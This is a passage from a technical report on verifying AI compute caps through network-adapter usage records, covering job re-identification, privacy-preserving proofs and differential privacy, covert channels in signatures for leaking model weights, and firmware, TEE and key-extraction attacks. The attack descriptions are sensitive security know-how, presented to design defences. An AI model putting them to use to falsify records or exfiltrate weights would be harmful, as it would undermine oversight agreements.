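Google replaced the names of jobs and users with codes that nobody could reverse without a secret key. Each job kept its code when it ran again, so that researchers could follow it over time. Reiss and colleagues recognised that a reader could still identify a service from how its jobs behaved. If many tasks with the same code ended abnormally on the day of a publicised Gmail outage, a reader could guess that the code stood for Gmail. Even without an outage, daily and weekly patterns can show what kind of service a code represents.

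Anyone with the records can compare them with public announcements of new AI models and of which companies will use cloud providers' largest clusters. If a very large job ends a few weeks before a company releases a model, and the company is known to rent that data centre, the pseudonym offers little protection. Customers also know when their own jobs started, so a customer could find its job in the records, learn which adapters it had used and look up who used them next.

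A rough calculation shows that it takes little outside information to identify a customer's job in the records. Suppose a provider's records contain 10,000 jobs in a 30-day month, with start times spread evenly. Someone who knows the minute when a customer's job started could single it out about four times in five. Someone who knows only the day would have about 333 candidates. In the project that Konishi and colleagues observed, only 3.3% of jobs used 17 servers or more, and at that rate 11 of the 333 would be that large. Of the jobs on 17 to 32 servers, 13.6% ran for more than a week. If the same share held for all 11, only one or two would have run that long.

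Those percentages come from a single project on 100 servers, so a large cloud would have different ones. But the few large jobs would still stand out, and these are the jobs an AI agreement is most likely to cover.

Repeated work can also have a recognisable profile. In *Characterization and Identification of HPC Applications at Leadership Computing Facility*, Liu, Lewis and colleagues studied a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. They described each program run with seven measurements, including the share of time spent communicating, arithmetic speed and how often it used memory. They trained a classifier on 70% of their 127,585 runs from 2018. On the remaining 30%, it was 99.5% accurate at labelling each run as one of the 20 most common programs or as "other". Runs by the same user also often clustered together when plotted.

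This is good evidence that a summary of a whole job can identify a program, but weaker evidence about usage records. Most of the seven figures came from processors and memory, which an adapter doesn't measure, and the programs were mostly scientific. The split was random, so many test runs were probably near-repeats of runs in the training data. A Verifier would find it harder to recognise a customer's new model.

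### What remains when the records get coarser

The table below compares levels of detail. "Demonstrated" means someone has made the inference from real data of that kind, though usually for maintenance or research rather than to uncover secrets.

| Level of detail | Demonstrated | Reasoned only |
|---|---|---|
| Each flow, with endpoints | Which devices share a job, when steps occur, how the developer divides the work | Size of the model |
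| Each adapter, every second | Number of replicas and order of pipeline stages, if the number of GPUs is known | Size of the model |
| Each adapter, every minute | Uneven use of the adapters in one server | Step time and size of the model, if bursts are regular; interruptions |
| Each job | Change from general training to fine-tuning; identity of a program, with processor and memory data | Weights multiplied by steps; approximate size of the model; identity of the customer |
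| Whole data centre, every month | None found | Growth of the business; number of tokens sold |

The uneven use in the third row comes from a job on 32 servers. On one server, six adapters peaked at about 18.9 gigabytes per second and the other two at about 8. Konishi and colleagues found the same imbalance inside the server, so even one-minute totals can show something about how a job uses its GPUs.

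Summing records across adapters hides more than only lengthening the period each record covers. Konishi and colleagues also had totals from network switches, but could not assign them to particular jobs because each switch carried traffic from every job in its part of the cluster. One six-server job was enough to distort the figures for a larger one. However, a Verifier with only such totals could not check a threshold for a single training run.

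Even a monthly total for a whole data centre can be commercially sensitive. Suppose a company uses a data centre only to answer text queries, and its adapters send out one petabyte in a month. At the earlier figure of roughly 200 bytes per token, that is about 5 trillion tokens. If the company charges $10 per million tokens, a price it would publish on its website, those tokens are worth about $50 million. Free users, discounts and images would make the estimate less accurate, but a total that doubled in six months would still suggest the business was growing fast.

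Google kept the size of its whole fleet secret by publishing records from only one cluster. A Prover could not do this under compute accounting, which has to cover every known chip. Unless the parties use cryptography to check the sum without revealing it, the Verifier will learn the size of the Prover's fleet, no matter how long a period each record covers.

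## How to limit what the verifier learns

To check a cap on computing, the Verifier only needs to know whether the total is below the cap. If a program that both sides have approved adds up the records and signs the answer, the Prover does not have to share the figures. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) lists privacy-preserving verification among the problems still to solve. Partial solutions come from statistics, carbon accounting and nuclear arms control.

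### Yes-or-no answers

Suppose an agreement limits a data centre to 1,000,000 GPU-hours a month, where a GPU-hour is one GPU in use for one hour. The program can calculate GPU-hours from the job times and a list of the hardware in each server, since an adapter does not count them. If the server in the sample record has eight GPUs, its job of 19.5 hours used 156 GPU-hours. The program adds up the GPU-hours for all the servers and signs a statement with the month, the cap and one word, "below" or "above".

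This keeps the exact total secret, but the Verifier can no longer do its own calculations. It could not, for example, notice that the total had halved in a month when the data centre's electricity use stayed the same. The Verifier also has to trust the program, so the computer that runs it needs attestation, as the adapters do.

The total stays secret only if the Verifier cannot keep changing the question. Say the true total is 640,000 GPU-hours:

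1. Is it below 500,000? No.
2. Is it below 750,000? Yes.
3. Is it below 625,000? No.
4. Is it below 687,500? Yes.

After four answers, the Verifier knows the total to within 62,500 GPU-hours. Each further answer halves the range, so the Verifier knows the total to within 1,000 GPU-hours after ten answers and to within one GPU-hour after twenty.

Even with a fixed cap, the Verifier can learn too much if it can choose which servers or days the question covers. A fixed question can also reveal a lot if the program answers it too often. Suppose the Prover must also report when its monthly total passes 300,000 GPU-hours, and the program checks every evening. If the answer changes on the twelfth evening, the Verifier can infer that the Prover has averaged about 25,000 to 27,000 GPU-hours a day, equivalent to 1,040 to 1,140 GPUs running around the clock.

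The parties should agree on the cap, the period and the list of servers in advance, and the program should sign one answer per period. Any change to the question should require both parties' signatures. The program must also keep a record of which questions it has answered, even after a restart.

### Adding noise to a total

Compute accounting needs numbers, so a yes or no is not enough. Differential privacy makes it possible to publish a total while hiding how much any one customer contributed, by adding random noise. Biswas and Cormode (2022), in *Verifiable Differential Privacy*, give the standard definition. Take two sets of records, *X* and *X*′, that differ only in one customer's data. A method *M* is differentially private if, for every set *T* of possible results:

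Pr[*M*(*X*) in *T*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*X*′) in *T*] + δ

The smaller the number ε, the stronger the privacy protection. δ allows for a tiny chance that the protection fails, and is zero in the simplest methods. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, no result is more than about 2.7 times as likely with the customer's data as without it. A competitor who thought there was a 50% chance that a certain company had used the data centre could become at most 73% sure after seeing the total.

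Suppose no customer can use more than 10,000 GPU-hours a month. Adding or removing one customer then changes the total by at most 10,000. A common method draws the noise from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical around zero and makes large values exponentially rarer. The scale of the noise is the largest possible change divided by ε:

scale = 10,000 ÷ 1 = 10,000 GPU-hours

The noise scale is 1% of the 1,000,000 GPU-hour cap, and the noise stays within 30,000 GPU-hours about 95% of the time. This leaves the Verifier uncertain about totals near the cap. A true total of 1,010,000 would appear to comply about 18% of the time, and a true total of 990,000 would appear to break the rule equally often. To avoid accusing a Prover exactly at the cap more than once in 200 months, the Verifier could act only on results above about 1,046,000.

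The protection weakens with each release because the values of ε add up. For a customer included all year, 12 monthly totals with ε = 1 give a combined ε of 12. Since e¹² is about 160,000, this is practically no guarantee. To keep ε at 1 for the whole year, each month would need noise with a scale of 120,000, or 12% of the cap.

Publishing the same month's total repeatedly with fresh noise is also risky, because averaging 100 such answers reduces the typical error from about 14,000 GPU-hours to 1,400. The program should therefore draw the noise once and give everyone the same answer.

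Differential privacy cannot hide a large run by a company that has the data centre to itself. If the company uses 800,000 GPU-hours, noise with a scale of 10,000 barely disguises the figure. Hiding the whole run would take noise with a scale of at least 800,000, which would make the total useless. The program could cap each customer's count at 10,000 GPU-hours, but that would leave out nearly all of the run. The method suits a cloud provider with many small customers, but agreements on AI mostly concern the largest users.

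### Who chooses the noise

Biswas and Cormode point out that whoever publishes the total can use the noise to hide a false figure. If the true total is 1,030,000, the Prover could publish 990,000 and blame the difference on noise. The Verifier cannot be allowed to see or choose the noise, because it could then subtract the noise from the published total and learn the true one.

Biswas and Cormode solve this by making the noise from many coin flips that neither side controls. Each coin works like this:

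1. The Prover secretly picks 0 or 1 and sends a commitment to it.
2. The Prover proves that the committed value is 0 or 1 without showing which.
3. The two sides generate a public random bit together. Each commits to a random number, then both reveal their numbers, and the sum determines the bit.
4. If the public bit is 1, the Prover switches its secret bit. If the public bit is 0, the secret bit stays the same.

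The final bit is fair because the Prover chose its secret bit before seeing the public one, and private because the Verifier never learns the secret bit. The Prover adds up the coins and includes the sum in the published total, and the Verifier uses the commitments to check the addition.

The published protocol is for counts, such as the number of customers who used more than 1,000 GPU-hours, so a total of GPU-hours would need an adapted version. The protocol also adds more noise than the Laplace method. For a count with ε = 1 and δ = one in a million, Biswas and Cormode's formula requires about 1,450 coins. The sum of the coin flips typically differs from its average by about 19, compared with one or two for Laplace noise. The formula is conservative, so fewer coins might be enough.

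The Prover also learns the noise before the Verifier sees the result. If the noise were unfavourable, the Prover could claim that its computer had crashed and ask to start again. An agreement should therefore treat an abandoned attempt as a missed report or require the Prover to finish with the same coins.

### Opening a few records and adding up the rest

Another option is for the Prover to commit to every record and later open only the ones the Verifier selects. To make each commitment, the Prover has to hash the value together with a long random number and keep that number secret until it opens the record. Otherwise, if the Verifier knows that the value is a whole number below 1,000,000, it can hash all the possibilities and look for a match.

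The Verifier picks records at random after the Prover has committed to them. It sees those records in full but learns nothing about the contents of the others. The sample does not need to grow with the fleet. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, calculates that if one record in 1,000 is false, 3,000 checks have a 95% chance of including at least one false record. If a fleet produces 144 million records a day, the Prover would open only 0.002% of them. However, a hidden job that affected just 50 records would almost certainly go undetected. The Verifier also needs something to compare an opened record with, such as a peer's record.

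When several companies hold the records, they can use secure aggregation to calculate a combined total without showing each other their own. Each company splits its figure into two random shares and sends them to two servers run by different organisations. Here is an example with three cloud providers:

| Provider | True GPU-hours | Share for server 1 | Share for server 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300,000 | 812,000 | −512,000 |
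| B | 250,000 | −140,000 | 390,000 |
| C | 400,000 | 95,000 | 305,000 |
| Total | 950,000 | 767,000 | 183,000 |

Each server publishes only its total, and the two totals add up to 950,000. In practice, the shares come from a much larger range, so one share on its own reveals nothing.

This method could help detect compute structuring, because cloud providers could work out a developer's combined use while keeping their own figures secret. At least three providers would have to take part, because with only two, each could subtract its own figure from the total to get the other's. The method also fails if the two servers share their data.

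Biswas and Cormode describe a further weakness in Prio and Poplar, two secure aggregation systems that Mozilla has deployed. A dishonest server can make an honest participant's data fail the validity check, so that the system leaves it out. A participant who cooperates with that server can also get invalid data accepted without the honest server being able to tell. Biswas and Cormode propose that participants publish commitments to their shares, so that anyone can check which data belongs in the total.

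### Proving that a hidden sum is below a cap

When one Prover holds all the records, it can use a zero-knowledge proof to convince the Verifier that a statement about the records is true without revealing anything else about them. Secure aggregation is little use in this case.

One way to prove that a sum is below a cap uses commitments that can be added while they are still closed. To commit to a number *x*, the committing party picks a random number *r* and calculates:

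C(*x*, *r*) = *g*^*x* × *h*^*r*

Here *g* and *h* are fixed public values in a number system where nobody knows a practical way to work back from the result to *x* and *r*, or how *g* and *h* are related. Multiplying two commitments adds their exponents, which gives a commitment to the sum of the two numbers. With a cap of 1,000,000 GPU-hours, the protocol could go like this:

1. A counting program on each server's DPU commits to the server's GPU-hours for the month and signs the commitment. Only the Prover receives the number itself and the random value.
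2. The Verifier checks the signatures and makes sure that every server on its list has exactly one commitment.
3. The Verifier multiplies all the commitments, which gives a commitment to the total, *S*.
4. The Verifier divides *g*^1,000,000 by the result. This gives a commitment to the unused part of the cap, 1,000,000 − *S*.
5. The Prover writes the unused part as a binary number with 20 digits and commits to each digit separately. It chooses the random values so that they combine to match the commitment in step 4.
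6. The Prover proves that each committed digit is 0 or 1.
7. The Verifier combines the digits' commitments, giving them weights of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and checks that the result equals the commitment in step 4.

If the total is 937,500, the unused part is 62,500, or 00001111010000100100 in binary. If the total is 1,030,000, the unused part is −30,000. Arithmetic in this number system wraps around, so −30,000 becomes a number too large to fit in 20 binary digits, and the Prover cannot complete the proof.

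Step 6 uses random challenges. The Verifier sends a random number, and the Prover splits it into two challenges, one for the statement "the digit is 0" and one for "the digit is 1". The Prover can fake the proof of a false statement if it chooses that statement's challenge in advance. Because the two challenges must add up to the Verifier's number, the Prover can choose only one in advance, so it can fake only one proof. The Verifier cannot tell which proof is fake. Biswas and Cormode use the same kind of proof and commitment to check the coin flips that make up their noise.

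The Verifier learns only which servers sent commitments and that the total is at most 1,000,000. Twenty such proofs with different caps would still reveal the total, just as twenty signed answers would.

*Emission Impossible* (Man, Jaffer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a related scheme for carbon emissions from data centres. A cloud provider would prove that it had correctly calculated a customer's emissions from three numbers: the carbon intensity of the electricity, the data centre's total energy use and the customer's share. Smart meters would sign the energy readings, and a chain of certificates would link each meter to a trusted authority. The customer would see its own emissions and the authority's public key, but not the readings or the name of the electricity supplier.

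The same idea could be used to hide which adapter signed a usage record. The Prover would prove that each record has a valid signature from some adapter on the approved list, without revealing which one. Nobody could then follow an adapter from one customer to the next. But the proof would also have to show that every adapter on the list appears exactly once, or the Prover could leave out the busy ones.

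Man and colleagues suggest a similar check for energy, in which all customers' shares must add up to 100%, but they leave the proof for future work. They also acknowledge that no proof can validate missing data. Their scheme has an advantage over usage records because the electricity supplier bills the data centre from the same meters, and so has its own reason to make sure that nobody has bypassed them. When a company runs its own jobs on its own adapters, nobody outside the company has a similar interest in the byte counts.

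### The cost of a proof

The protocol for a single sum should take little computation. An ordinary server would probably need a few seconds to multiply 100,000 commitments and prove 20 digits. Proofs that work for any question about a log are much slower.

In *Towards Verifiable Network Telemetry without Special Purpose Hardware*, An, Zhu and colleagues (2025) measured the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs for NetFlow records, which describe individual flows of traffic. They simulated four routers on one 16-core machine. Each router published a hash of its log every five seconds. The operator then combined the logs and proved that it had done so correctly, using software that can produce a zero-knowledge proof for an ordinary program. The operator could then answer questions about the combined log, such as the total for all traffic between two addresses, with a separate proof for each answer.

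| Task with 3,000 records | Result |
|---|---|
| Proving that the combined log is correct | About 87 minutes |
| Proving the answer to one question | About 16 minutes |
| Checking a proof | 3 milliseconds |
| Size of a proof | 256 bytes |

The Prover therefore does almost all the work. Combining the log took about 1.7 seconds per record. At that rate, the same machine would need about two days to combine one daily record from each of 100,000 adapters, and almost eight years to combine a day's records if each adapter produced one every minute.

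These times should fall considerably. An and colleagues found that most of the work went into updating a Merkle tree inside the proof, which takes about 35,000 hashes for 3,000 records. They cite a specialised proof system that handles 600,000 hashes per second on a laptop. The Prover could also divide the log among many machines or use GPUs.

An and colleagues assume that the routers record traffic honestly. Their system detects only changes the operator makes after publishing the hashes, so faster proofs would not make the original counts more trustworthy.

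### Letting the records in and only the answer out

Instead of proving the answer mathematically, the two sides could calculate it in a place that they both control. Cankaya proposes an isolated facility inside the Prover's data centre, with zero-knowledge proofs as a possible replacement once they are cheap enough. Applied to usage records, it would work like this:

1. The Verifier sends its question over a link that carries data in only one direction.
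2. The Prover supplies the records, and the facility checks them against the earlier commitments.
3. Three computers work out the answer separately. The Prover trusts one of them, the Verifier another and a third party the last, and their hardware and software come from different suppliers.
4. The answer leaves the facility only if all three computers agree, and both sides receive it.

The facility can use much more detailed data than the Verifier could see. It could read every adapter's list of peers, trace the connections to find the size of a cluster, and release only the words "within the limit". If it found a problem, it could release the hash of the suspicious record and leave the two sides to decide what to do next.

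Nuclear inspectors have used the same principle. Cankaya describes CIVET, a system that analyses radiation readings from a warhead on simple hardware with jointly developed software. It gives inspectors only a pass or fail result, because the readings themselves could reveal the weapon's design. Another system, TRIS, does a similar job with custom hardware.

The Verifier's computer could still leak a little information by failing on purpose. If its output differs from that of the other two, no answer comes out, and the Verifier learns one bit. If it can fail on any one day of a 30-day month, or not at all, it has 31 options and can send almost five bits. Cankaya therefore proposes a limit on the number of faults, after which both sides investigate. Releasing answers only at fixed times would also help.

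Usage records need a much simpler facility than the one Cankaya describes, which would also rerun samples of the Prover's AI computations. An ordinary computer can add up the 28.8 gigabytes of records that 100,000 adapters produce in a day, and the short program needed to do this is easier to inspect.

Cankaya doubts, however, that aggregate figures such as total training operations are enough to detect secret AI development. This is a strong objection to using totals to enforce rules about which models a company may run or what those models may do. The objection is weaker for a simple cap on computing, but the Verifier must still know that no records are missing.

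Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, suggests putting the facility in a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. The Verifier could then also keep its tests secret, so the Prover could not prepare for them. Cankaya would rather keep confidential data, even when encrypted, inside the Prover's own building. Usage records are less sensitive than model weights, so a shared site seems more realistic for the records than for the data behind the models.

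A simpler version already exists. Harack reports that the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic inspected each other's code and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation. The demonstration relied on confidential computing, hardware features that keep data secret while a chip processes it. Harack thinks this hardware is probably good enough for commercial models but would not rely on it against a determined attack by the United States or China.

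### Secrets hidden in the record itself

All these remedies limit what the Verifier can learn from a record that contains no hidden data. But the Verifier, or a manufacturer under its government's influence, might have tampered with the DPU's firmware so that it hides stolen data in records that look normal. That data could include model weights, which pass through the DPU whenever a server loads a model over the network.

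This danger first came up in nuclear arms control. The United States considered moving its missiles among a larger number of silos, so that the Soviet Union could count them but not find them. According to the ScienceBlogs article *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018), the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons realised that a Soviet-built cryptographic module could secretly encode the missiles' locations in the American answers. The US National Security Agency thought the method would be easy to block in practice.

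Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, later showed how to hide messages in ordinary digital signatures. In a scheme invented by Taher Elgamal, the signer of a message *m* picks a new random number *r* each time and publishes two values, *x* and *y*. The value *x* depends on *r*, and *y* satisfies this equation, with arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed size:

*m* = *u* × *x* + *r* × *y*

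Anyone who knows the private key *u* can solve the equation for *r*. A dishonest signer can therefore use a secret message in place of *r*, and an accomplice who has the key can read it. Everyone else sees a valid signature and can't tell that it hides a message.

ECDSA, a widely used scheme, works similarly. If the 96-byte signature in the 200-byte record is an ECDSA signature, *r* can carry about 48 bytes of leaked data. With one record per minute, a fleet of 100,000 adapters could leak about 6.9 gigabytes a day. At that rate, the weights of a model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, would leak in about 20 days. If the adapters signed once an hour instead, it would take more than three years.

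Other parts of a one-minute record can hide information too:

| Part of the record | What it could hide | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Random value in the signature | About 48 bytes | Let the Prover help to choose it |
| Last digits of each byte total | About 30 bits | Round to whole gigabytes |
| Exact time of sending, to the millisecond | About 16 bits | Send at fixed times |
| Unused flags and empty space | One bit for each free bit | Require zeros |
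| Whether the record arrives at all | 1 bit | Limit the number of missing records |

Rounding loses the Verifier very little information, because the adapter in the sample record sends about 900 gigabytes a minute. Cankaya would also leave timestamps out of outgoing messages, since nobody can check their last digits. Both sides would instead note when each message arrives. If the records cover fixed periods, the Verifier can work out the period from the sequence number.

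The Prover also needs to see everything that leaves. Cankaya and colleagues propose a passive splitter, a piece of glass without electronics that divides the light in an optical fibre and gives the Prover a copy of every bit. The Prover can then compare each record with its own figures and check the format. The Prover must be able to read the record to do this, so any encryption to keep out third parties should happen after the splitter.

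The light itself might carry hidden signals in its timing or colour. To remove them, the Prover can run a relay that converts the light into an electrical signal, waits until the scheduled time and sends a new pulse of light. If the relay changed a record, the signature would no longer be valid. The relay could still delay or drop records, but fixed sending times would make that obvious.

Seeing every bit does not help the Prover with the random value in a signature, since a hidden message can look just as random. Joint coin-flipping solves this problem, with one complication. The final value of *r* has to stay secret, because anyone who learned it could calculate the private key. In Elgamal's scheme, *x* is a public number *w* raised to the power *r*, so the card and the Prover could choose *r* as follows:

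1. The card picks a secret number *v* and sends *w*^*v* to the Prover.
2. The Prover replies with a random number *b*.
3. The card signs the record with *r* = *v* + *b*.
4. The Prover checks that *x* equals *w*^*v* × *w*^*b*.

The card fixes *v* before it knows *b*, so it cannot choose *r* to encode a hidden message. The Prover never learns *v*, so the private key stays safe. The card could still withhold its signature for some values of *r*, which is another reason to limit missing records. Alternatively, the parties could use a signature scheme that allows only one valid signature for each record, which would remove the random value.

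The two sides can generate random values that do not have to stay secret by each committing to a number, then revealing both and combining them. Cankaya and colleagues would generate these values in bulk beforehand and use them in a strict order to avoid slowing traffic. The nonce in an attestation request could come from the same supply. If the Verifier chose all 32 bytes of the nonce itself, it could use them to send a secret command to firmware it had tampered with.

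## Whether the device reports its counts truthfully

A Verifier that tampered with a DPU would probably want it to leak secrets, whereas a Prover would want it to undercount. An undercount would still carry a valid signature, so whether the Verifier can believe a figure depends on everyone who could have influenced it on its way from the cable to the signature:

| Link | Who has to be honest and careful | What a failure could do |
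|---|---|---|
| Counting circuits | The chip's designer, the designer's suppliers and the factory | Skip some packets for the life of the card |
| Boot code | The manufacturer | Let unapproved firmware start |
| Vendor firmware | The manufacturer, and anyone who can make it sign an update | Hide or reset counters, or let an intruder in |
| Counting program | Its authors and reviewers | Add up wrongly or ignore readings |
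| Clock | Whoever supplies the time | Stretch or shift the recorded periods |
| Key store | The chip's designer | Let someone sign records without the card |
| The card in its rack | The Prover | Expose every other link to tools and probes |

A falsified clock is the easiest problem to catch. If the Prover made the clock run 10% slow, the card would take almost 67 minutes to complete an hour of records, so the Verifier would receive the first hourly hash nearly seven minutes late.

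The manufacturer is much harder to check, and it is involved in most of the links. Bellemare (2024), in *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs*, lists dependence on the manufacturer as a serious limitation of trusted execution environments (TEEs), protected areas of a processor that shield a program from the rest of the computer. How much this matters depends on who is checking whom. A Chinese Verifier checking an American data centre would have to consider whether the US government could make NVIDIA sign dishonest firmware. An American Verifier checking the same cards in a Chinese data centre would have less reason to worry about that.

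### Flaws in the adapter's firmware

An attacker can exploit an honest manufacturer's mistakes to take over a card whose firmware is genuine. Two flaws published on 1 July 2026 affect cards that several tenants share. According to *CVE-2025-23351* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, a user with access to one virtual adapter on a ConnectX or BlueField card might be able to run code on the card itself. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-54608* (2026) describes a nearly identical flaw. Both have a severity score of 9.0 out of 10, as does a flaw in BlueField-3's virtual network devices reported in Cyber Security News' *NVIDIA BlueField Vulnerability Enables Code Execution Attacks*.

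Earlier flaws affected other parts of the card:

- **Management controller.** Tanzania's computer emergency team warned in TZ-CERT's *TZCERT-SU-24-0075 (NVIDIA Security Update)* that flaws in the controllers of BlueField-2 and BlueField-3 could give an attacker control of the system. NVIDIA released updates.
- **Network firmware.** NIST's *CVE-2024-0106 Detail*, from the US vulnerability database, describes a 2024 flaw in BlueField's ConnectX firmware that could allow data tampering.
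- **Settings.** INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23256* (2025) reports that someone with local access could change BlueField's configuration without proper authorisation.
- **Telemetry software.** INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23257* (2025) describes how a user with few rights could gain more through a package from CollectX, NVIDIA's telemetry software.
- **Management interface.** NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) of 21 October fixed a flaw that let an attacker run code on BlueField and ConnectX cards.

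Attestation might not reveal such an attack. The signed hashes describe the firmware the card loaded at startup, and they can stay the same if an intruder takes over the running firmware later.

heise online's *Nvidia security vulnerabilities* knew of no attacks using the September 2025 flaws when the patches came out. That is only mildly reassuring here, because a Prover has advantages that an ordinary attacker lacks. It owns the cards, can practise on spares for months and can leave old firmware installed.

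The Verifier could refuse records from cards with outdated firmware, but patches take time to reach customers. AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory* lists corrected versions for the September flaws. The server maker Dell did not publish its own notice, *Security Update for NVIDIA Bluefield, ConnectX and DOCA Vulnerabilities* (2026), until 26 February, almost six months after the flaws became public. The notice refers owners of BlueField-2 and BlueField-3 cards to NVIDIA for the configuration flaw. The wait may have been shorter in the summer of 2026. AhnLab's *Security Update Advisory for NVIDIA (Networking Bluefield ConnectX) Products* (2026) dates a set of patches to 28 July, less than four weeks after the two tenant flaws appeared, though the patches may not cover those flaws.

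An agreement would probably need to set a deadline for patching cards and require a mark on every record made before the update. Rejecting records from unpatched cards at once could leave the Verifier unable to monitor a whole data centre for weeks, but if the Verifier accepted them indefinitely, a Prover could deliberately leave a known flaw unpatched.

Petrie and Aarne propose that a device should accept new firmware only after several named parties have approved it. That would stop a government from quietly ordering a dishonest version, but it would also delay urgent patches, since each party would want to review the code first.

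### Smaller code and stronger isolation

The counting program could be short. If its code were public, both sides could review every line and compile it themselves to confirm that its hash matches the approved one.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes how reviews of this kind found mistakes in the firmware of AMD's security processor, a small processor inside AMD's server chips that handles attestation. AMD and Google audited the firmware before AMD released its current protection for virtual machines, and found multiple vulnerabilities. In 2023 AMD published part of the source code, and an outside researcher then found more flaws, including typing errors and missing checks on input. Independent review therefore looks worthwhile, but two rounds of it did not make the chip safe.

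Most of the BlueField flaws above were in interfaces that a counting program does not need. Even a short, correct program would be at risk if an intruder could change its memory through one of those interfaces, so the program has to be isolated from everything else on the card.

*SNO*, by Liao, Wu and colleagues, presents a design for this kind of isolation on adapters that contain an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure. A cloud customer loads its own packet-processing circuit onto a card that the cloud provider controls. The card starts from an image that the provider cannot alter. A manager program in a protected area of the card's processor handles attestation and loads the customer's circuit. Another component encrypts and authenticates data passing between that circuit and the provider's. In tests and simulations with five kinds of packet processing, the protection added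 at most 96 nanoseconds of delay.

A Verifier could take the customer's place and load a counting circuit onto the Prover's card. But Liao and colleagues assume that the provider follows the agreed procedures and only tries to spy, whereas a Prover running a forbidden job would have no reason to follow them. The provider's circuits also deliver the packets, and the design does not defend against a provider that withholds some. The counting circuit could therefore be secure and still miss much of the traffic. To avoid this, it would need to read counters at the physical port that the Prover could neither bypass nor reset.

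Liao and colleagues also trust the card's manufacturer and leave out attacks that infer secrets from power use or other side effects. An earlier design, S-NIC, is closer to how BlueField works because it isolates software running on the adapter's processor rather than circuits.

### The adapter compared with the GPU

A GPU's counters cover the computation itself, but they are easier for the Prover to falsify. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) write that the counters can be "reset, forged, or suppressed" by a privileged host. Even Nvidia's H100 has no built-in way to keep a sealed log. Ansari rates reusing these counters as the weakest of three designs for measuring computation on the chip, because Nvidia meant them for debugging and they can be reached through firmware interfaces.

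A DPU in restricted-host mode has an advantage in reporting its counts truthfully, at least while the Prover does not also control the card's own processor. The DPU's signature on a GPU's readings would not make them more accurate.

Monfared and colleagues test how busy a GPU is without relying on any counter. They send it calculations that it can finish in time only if it is not too busy with other work, and measure how long the answers take. They describe the results as indications of use rather than proof.

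Building trustworthy counters into the accelerator would be slow. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with new built-in hardware would displace older ones in frontier AI 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work. A replacement adapter could arrive sooner, but anyone adding parts after manufacture would have to protect a second supply chain.

### Attacks on boot code and keys

Someone who extracts a card's secret key can write any figure they like and sign it on another computer, so they no longer need to deceive the counting program.

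Shen and Qin showed that an attacker can extract the secret seed from which each of AMD's EPYC Milan server processors calculates its signing keys. Each firmware version has a different key. Old firmware cannot calculate the keys of newer versions, so breaking into an old version should not let anyone impersonate a new one. Shen and Qin exploited a flaw in the security processor's read-only boot code to run their own code on it, then obtained the seed through a weakness in the controls on the chip's fuses, where it is stored. With the seed, an attacker can forge a valid report for any firmware version. The attack needs full control of the server's software but no physical tools.

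Among other remedies, Shen and Qin suggest making the keys depend on a hash of the firmware's content, as in the DICE scheme described earlier. But DICE does not help if the first secret, *s*₀, leaks. A Prover that knew *s*₀ could take the published hash of the approved firmware and calculate H(*s*₀, H(*f*)), and then the record key, without running that firmware. The scheme's security therefore depends on hardware that never reveals *s*₀, and the manufacturer cannot change read-only boot code in cards it has already sold.

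Fault attacks can also bypass secure boot. The attacker briefly disturbs a chip's power supply so that the chip makes an error while checking a signature. Shen and Qin cite a 2021 attack that loaded unapproved firmware this way on three generations of AMD processors, and a 2023 attack that used similar techniques to extract secrets from AMD's firmware TPM. These results suggest that a log depending on a firmware TPM also needs physical protection, although BlueField-3's firmware TPM runs on different hardware and may not have the same weakness.

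Chip designers can add circuits that detect such disturbances, but the circuits take up space. Ansari doubts they would fit in one proposed security block for AI chips, which has only 40,000 transistors. An enclosure around a whole device leaves more room for defences.

### What the owner of the building can do

In 2025, researchers published several attacks on TEEs in server processors. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. The processor encrypts the protected data before it reaches the memory, but *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value. An attacker who can observe or redirect memory traffic can use that regularity to extract secrets.

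In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) obtained attestation keys from fully updated Intel servers with less than $1,000 of equipment, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. They also passed NVIDIA's GPU attestation with a response from a different computer while running work without any protection.

| Attack | Published | Affected | Physical access | Fix |
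|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | 30 September 2025 | Intel servers with DDR4 memory | Yes | None in software |
| Battering RAM | 2025 | Servers with DDR4 memory | Yes | Needs new hardware |
| TEE.fail | 28 October 2025 | Intel and AMD servers with DDR5 memory | Yes | Needs new hardware |
| Seed extraction | May 2026 | AMD EPYC Milan | No | AMD has issued an advisory |

SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue mitigations for TEE.fail. Both companies consider physical attacks out of scope and expect customers to use a data centre they trust. That expectation is reasonable for a customer who fears hackers, but under an AI agreement the party with physical access to the machines is the one that might cheat. *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation vouch for the machines it guards, which would not reassure a Verifier if that organisation were the Prover.

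These attacks targeted server processors, not DPUs. A DPU could have a similar weakness if its counting program kept keys or totals in separate memory chips protected by the same kind of encryption.

The low cost also affects how many devices could be attacked. Ansari argues that states could edit or probe individual chips in a laboratory but could not afford to do this to thousands. That seems right for attacks that require a microscope, but less so for those that use an interposer. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that WireTap extracted a signing key in under 45 minutes. If a similar attack worked on DPUs, one technician spending 45 minutes on each card could process 1,000 cards in 750 hours, or about 19 working weeks.

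If the Verifier keeps a list of cards and their keys, someone who steals a card's key can forge only that card's usage records. The Intel systems lacked this protection, so Chuang and colleagues could use a single key from one machine to forge reports for other computers.

### Seals and inspections

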